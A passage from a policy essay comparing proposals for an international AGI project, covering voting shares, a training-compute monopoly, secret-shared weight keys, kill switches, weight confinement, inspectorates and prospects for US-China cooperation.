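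Whether that restrains the United States depends on how the project counts votes. If every share carries a vote, the United States has 52 percent and needs other members' support to make major decisions. If companies buy the whole 23 percent, those shares carry no votes, so the United States has 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 percent of the vote, and could make major decisions alone. If only the founders vote, as they might before anyone else invests, it has 78 percent of the vote.

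The main text of MacAskill's proposal closes this gap by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The draft treaty in his appendix omits this requirement. Allies would need to restore it, because without it their votes might not affect the outcome on the questions they care about most.

### The monopoly and its benefits for outsiders

Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved it and checked that the model was not learning to automate AI research. That threshold is ten times the one in the abandoned American control on weights. A 1-gigawatt site with Blackwell chips could reach it in about 12 days, at the speed assumed earlier for JUPITER. The project's own training runs would be three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill wants the project to have a big enough lead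 to pause for months at dangerous points, and accepts that AGI might arrive sooner as a result.

Countries outside the project could qualify as "in good standing" if they verifiably stayed below the threshold and did not attack members. They would then receive:

- cheap but restricted access to the models over a network;
- the right to trade in AI products;
- a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty;
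- part of the 10 percent of equity, half of it divided equally between countries and half by population.

Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill favours being generous because he thinks a country that gains from the project has less reason to steal its weights, spy on it or cut corners to catch up. He also considers the arrangement fairer.

In terms of the two-team race model, the design is meant to both increase the lead and reduce enmity, whereas most forms of sharing improve one at the expense of the other. However, the equity would not reduce enmity much. China has nearly a fifth of the population outside the founding countries, so its share of the 10 percent would be about 1 percent of the project. The promise about sovereignty may be worth far more to Beijing, but it would be difficult to enforce against whoever controlled AGI.

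The project's benefits deter theft only if a government thinks it is likely enough to be caught and lose them. Suppose it values the benefits at 10 and a stolen copy of the weights at 4. It then gains from theft unless the chance of being caught is above 40 percent. If the copy is worth more than 10, even certain detection would not deter theft. The project would therefore still need very strong security, especially when the model is most valuable.

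### Dividing the key among members

MacAskill proposes to encrypt the weights, distribute parts to the founders, and make decryption possible only if two-thirds of them agree. His main worry here is that the United States might take over the project's data centres once it had AGI.

One way to do this is to give every founder a share of the decryption key. In threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979, a chosen number of members can rebuild the key, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

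Suppose five members share a key that is a number from 0 to 12, and any three should be able to recover it. The key is 7. A computer picks two more numbers at random from the same range, here 2 and 1, and uses them to calculate a share for each member x:

```
share = 7 + 2x + 1x², keeping only the remainder after division by 13
```

| Member (x) | 7 + 2x + x² | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
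| 2 | 15 | 2 |
| 3 | 22 | 9 |
| 4 | 31 | 5 |
| 5 | 42 | 3 |

The formula describes a curve, and the key is its value when x is 0. Three points are enough to determine the curve, so any three members can calculate that value. For two of the possible groups, the calculation is:

```
Members 1, 2 and 3:   3 × 10 − 3 × 2 + 9 = 33, remainder 7
Members 1, 3 and 4:   2 × 10 − 2 × 9 + 5 = 7
```

Members 1 and 2 alone can only work out that the key is the remainder when 24 plus member 3's share is divided by 13. If that share is 9, the key is 7, and if it is 10, the key is 8. Each of the 13 possible shares gives a different key, so all 13 keys are still equally likely. A real scheme works the same way but uses numbers about 78 digits long, so nobody could guess the key.

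Six of the nine founders would have to contribute their shares of the key to unlock the weights. The five intelligence allies could not do so without one of the chip countries, and any four founders could block access by refusing. But six of the other eight founders could unlock the weights without the United States, which Washington might not accept. The shares would also need protection against loss, because if four founders lost theirs, nobody could decrypt the model. The members would have to create the key jointly, since a single machine that made it could keep a copy.

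The scheme protects weights in storage, but chips need the actual weights to answer a question. The members must therefore decrypt the model somewhere, and whoever controls those machines could copy it. Dividing the layers between countries would avoid placing the full model at one site but make it slower. Confidential computing could help, though Brundage wrote in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that full-size models did not fit into the protected parts of existing chips.

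MacAskill would add kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. They would work best with the divided key. If a switch erased the key from the machines' memory, a country that had seized a data centre would need the help of five other founders to restart the model. The switch would not help if the country had already copied the decrypted weights.

### Keeping the weights in a few known places

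Scher and Thiergart propose confining the weights to the data centre where the developer trained the model, or to a few others. They rate this moderately feasible and expect it to take one to five years to develop. The security would have to stop insiders working for the host country as well as outside thieves, so they suggest that several countries run the security jointly and monitor it continuously.

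Confinement also makes it possible to monitor how people use the model. To check whether a model is helping someone make weapons, an inspector has to know about every running copy and confirm that each has the required filters. Knowing about every copy may be impossible if copies are spread among licensed national holders, but if the weights cannot leave two buildings, all use takes place there. The project could filter the questions and answers, and inspectors could check that the filters had been on by repeating a sample of the work in a data centre that every country trusted.

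A slow outgoing connection would make model weights harder to steal while still carrying the model's answers, which take up much less data. Suppose a site's connection is just fast enough to send a million tokens a second at four bytes each. A thief who took over the whole connection would need 29 days to copy out a 10-terabyte model, which gives guards plenty of time to notice. But a site that sends 100 million tokens a second needs a connection a hundred times as fast, which would cut the theft to about seven hours. Very large sites would therefore need additional controls on outgoing data.

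MacAskill wants half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. If all nine founders hosted a site, and each site had the 2 percent yearly risk of theft used as an illustration earlier, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 17 percent. One American site and one allied site would also meet his condition, and would lower that chance to 4 percent. The other seven founders could send inspectors and keep their shares of the key without hosting a copy.

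Human sources may be the quickest way to catch cheating. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff highly feasible within a year. They recommend asylum guarantees for whistleblowers and interviews on neutral ground. They also recommend keeping AI data centres away from military bases, because governments don't want foreign inspectors near their weapons.

### MAGIC and the versions of "CERN for AI"

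*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes further than MacAskill. It proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a global moratorium on everyone else, though companies could still build narrow models for particular tasks. Signatories would share the benefits equitably. *Taking control* (2023) describes closed facilities, an isolated network, security clearances and regular tests for weaknesses.

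MAGIC would end the race to build AGI if the moratorium held, but the 2023 proposal deliberately leaves aside how governments could agree on a moratorium or enforce it. MacAskill tries to secure agreement by offering investors a profit, the United States a majority and outsiders a reward for staying out of the race. This makes his project easier to imagine, but it is also less equal.

"CERN for AI" can mean almost any of these things. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wants companies and countries to pool their work in one civilian project that would eventually lead the field. He would start with secure chips and data centres, reach SL5 and agree on a safety plan, and only then combine research on capabilities, because thieves would otherwise get everyone's best ideas at once. Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* describes an earlier plan in which Belfield proposed an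 international laboratory alongside an inspectorate. Ian Hogarth, who later chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, suggested an "island", a highly secure joint laboratory for superintelligence research, according to Lawfare.

The European version has a different purpose. CFG's *CERN for AI* argues that a shared centre would let Europe build its own frontier models and depend less on others. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has likened her proposed European AI Research Council to CERN, according to CFG's *Why EU’s AI development needs a CERN moment*. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article in Science|Business, argues that the Commission's plans are too small to deserve the CERN name.

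| Proposal | Joint body's main task | Frontier training elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Build AGI through hired companies | Only with the project's approval |
| MAGIC | Do all advanced AI research | Banned |
| Brundage's CERN for AI | Pool security, safety and then capabilities | Continues, but far behind |
| CFG's CERN for AI | Build European frontier models | Continues |

The last column matters most for safety. A European laboratory could give governments more choice of supplier, but it would add a competitor. The first three proposals depend on one project getting well ahead of the rest or replacing them.

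### A laboratory or an inspectorate

Some critics think governments should build an inspectorate rather than a laboratory. They think safety suffers more from a lack of enforcement than from a lack of research. Merging the leading companies looks politically unrealistic, and a new public laboratory alongside them would start several generations behind and have no power over them. Governments could instead agree on limits that no developer may cross, then create a body like the IAEA to verify compliance. Nuclear and environmental agreements often developed in this order, with the detailed rules added later.

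Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, argues that inspection would help but would not prevent international crises. Inspectors could learn where the biggest data centres are and check that no chips had disappeared. They could not force a government to stop, or prevent rivals who distrusted their report from attacking it. A similar warning in Lawfare draws on the problems that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors had in Iran, Syria and Russia. A joint project would also reduce the motive for secret development, since a country that owns part of the leading model has less need to build its own.

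The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a monopoly cannot work without inspectors. Unless someone verifies that no country is training above 10²⁷ operations, the ban will restrain only the countries that choose to comply. It makes sense to set up an inspectorate first, since it can start without a joint laboratory and is useful even if governments never create one.

It should also be a separate organisation. *Taking control* would make MAGIC responsible for stopping illegal development by others, and under MacAskill's proposal the voting members would decide which countries were in good standing. In both cases, a body that benefits from having no competitors would judge whether a potential competitor had broken the rules. A country that lost its AI trade on that basis would have good reason to doubt that the decision was fair.

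### Disclosure without competitors

AI companies keep secrets partly to prevent theft and partly to stay ahead of competitors. Brundage points out that merging the companies would remove the competitive reason. Safety researchers now at different companies could compare failures openly, and the project could delay a model after a bad test without losing customers to a rival. Intelsat's members had free access to its technical data, and founders of an AGI project could have similar rights.

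Outsiders would have fewer ways to check what the project told them. Today a competitor can find a flaw that the developer missed, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, and Anthropic could judge how serious that flaw was by testing other companies' models. Under a monopoly there might be no comparable model to test. Governments would also own the project they were supposed to oversee, and even countries outside it would hold shares. This equity discourages theft, but it could also discourage criticism, because the shares would lose value if bad news came out.

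MacAskill's draft treaty requires extensive testing but does not require publishing the results or reporting incidents. Brundage, who pays more attention to disclosure, wants the public to know who can change a model's behaviour, staff to be able to expose false statements quickly, and leaders to lose their jobs if they deceive people. He also warns against too much secrecy, because outside experts find mistakes in security designs and because a secret project might look like an attempt to race ahead.

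Some of his security measures make that openness harder. He suggests testing a system in which each team knows only its part of the research, so that one leaker cannot reveal everything. But a whistleblower who sees only one part may not notice that the leadership is misleading the public about the whole project. The treaty could reduce this problem by giving a few independent testers access to every team, the finished models and the unedited results. It could also give them the right to publish a summary that the project's voting members could not block.

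### Could China join?

MacAskill's treaty would invite China to join as an ordinary member, since he assumes the United States would not accept it as a founder. Membership would let China buy frontier chips, which Washington now tries to prevent. In return, China would have to seek approval for its largest training runs from a project with an American majority. It would have no kill switch and no share of the key. Even if China bought the whole 23 percent, the founders could outvote it on major decisions with their 67 percent if they all agreed, but a founder with an average share could block them by siding with China.

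The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, though on a much smaller scale. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was due by November. China confirmed the plan but called it an AI dialogue; ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

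Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. It is unclear whether the dialogue itself held its November exchange.

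In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents to share with each other. Trump does not want to share the American lead, and he told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The United States had tightened its limits on chips and remote access days earlier.

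China is therefore very unlikely to join an AGI project in the next few years. It might accept the lesser status of a country in good standing, but even that requires proof that it has not trained a model above the threshold, which would probably mean allowing foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. Exchanging testing methods and incident reports could help build the necessary trust without giving either country access to the other's models or machines.

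Intelsat succeeded without the Soviet Union, its main rival, but the Soviets were well behind in communications satellites and had little need for an international network. China has strong AI developers, its own chip industry and good reason to want advanced AI. McGuire thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. If China stayed out, the project would still have a competitor and would have to withhold from it many results that a true monopoly could publish.
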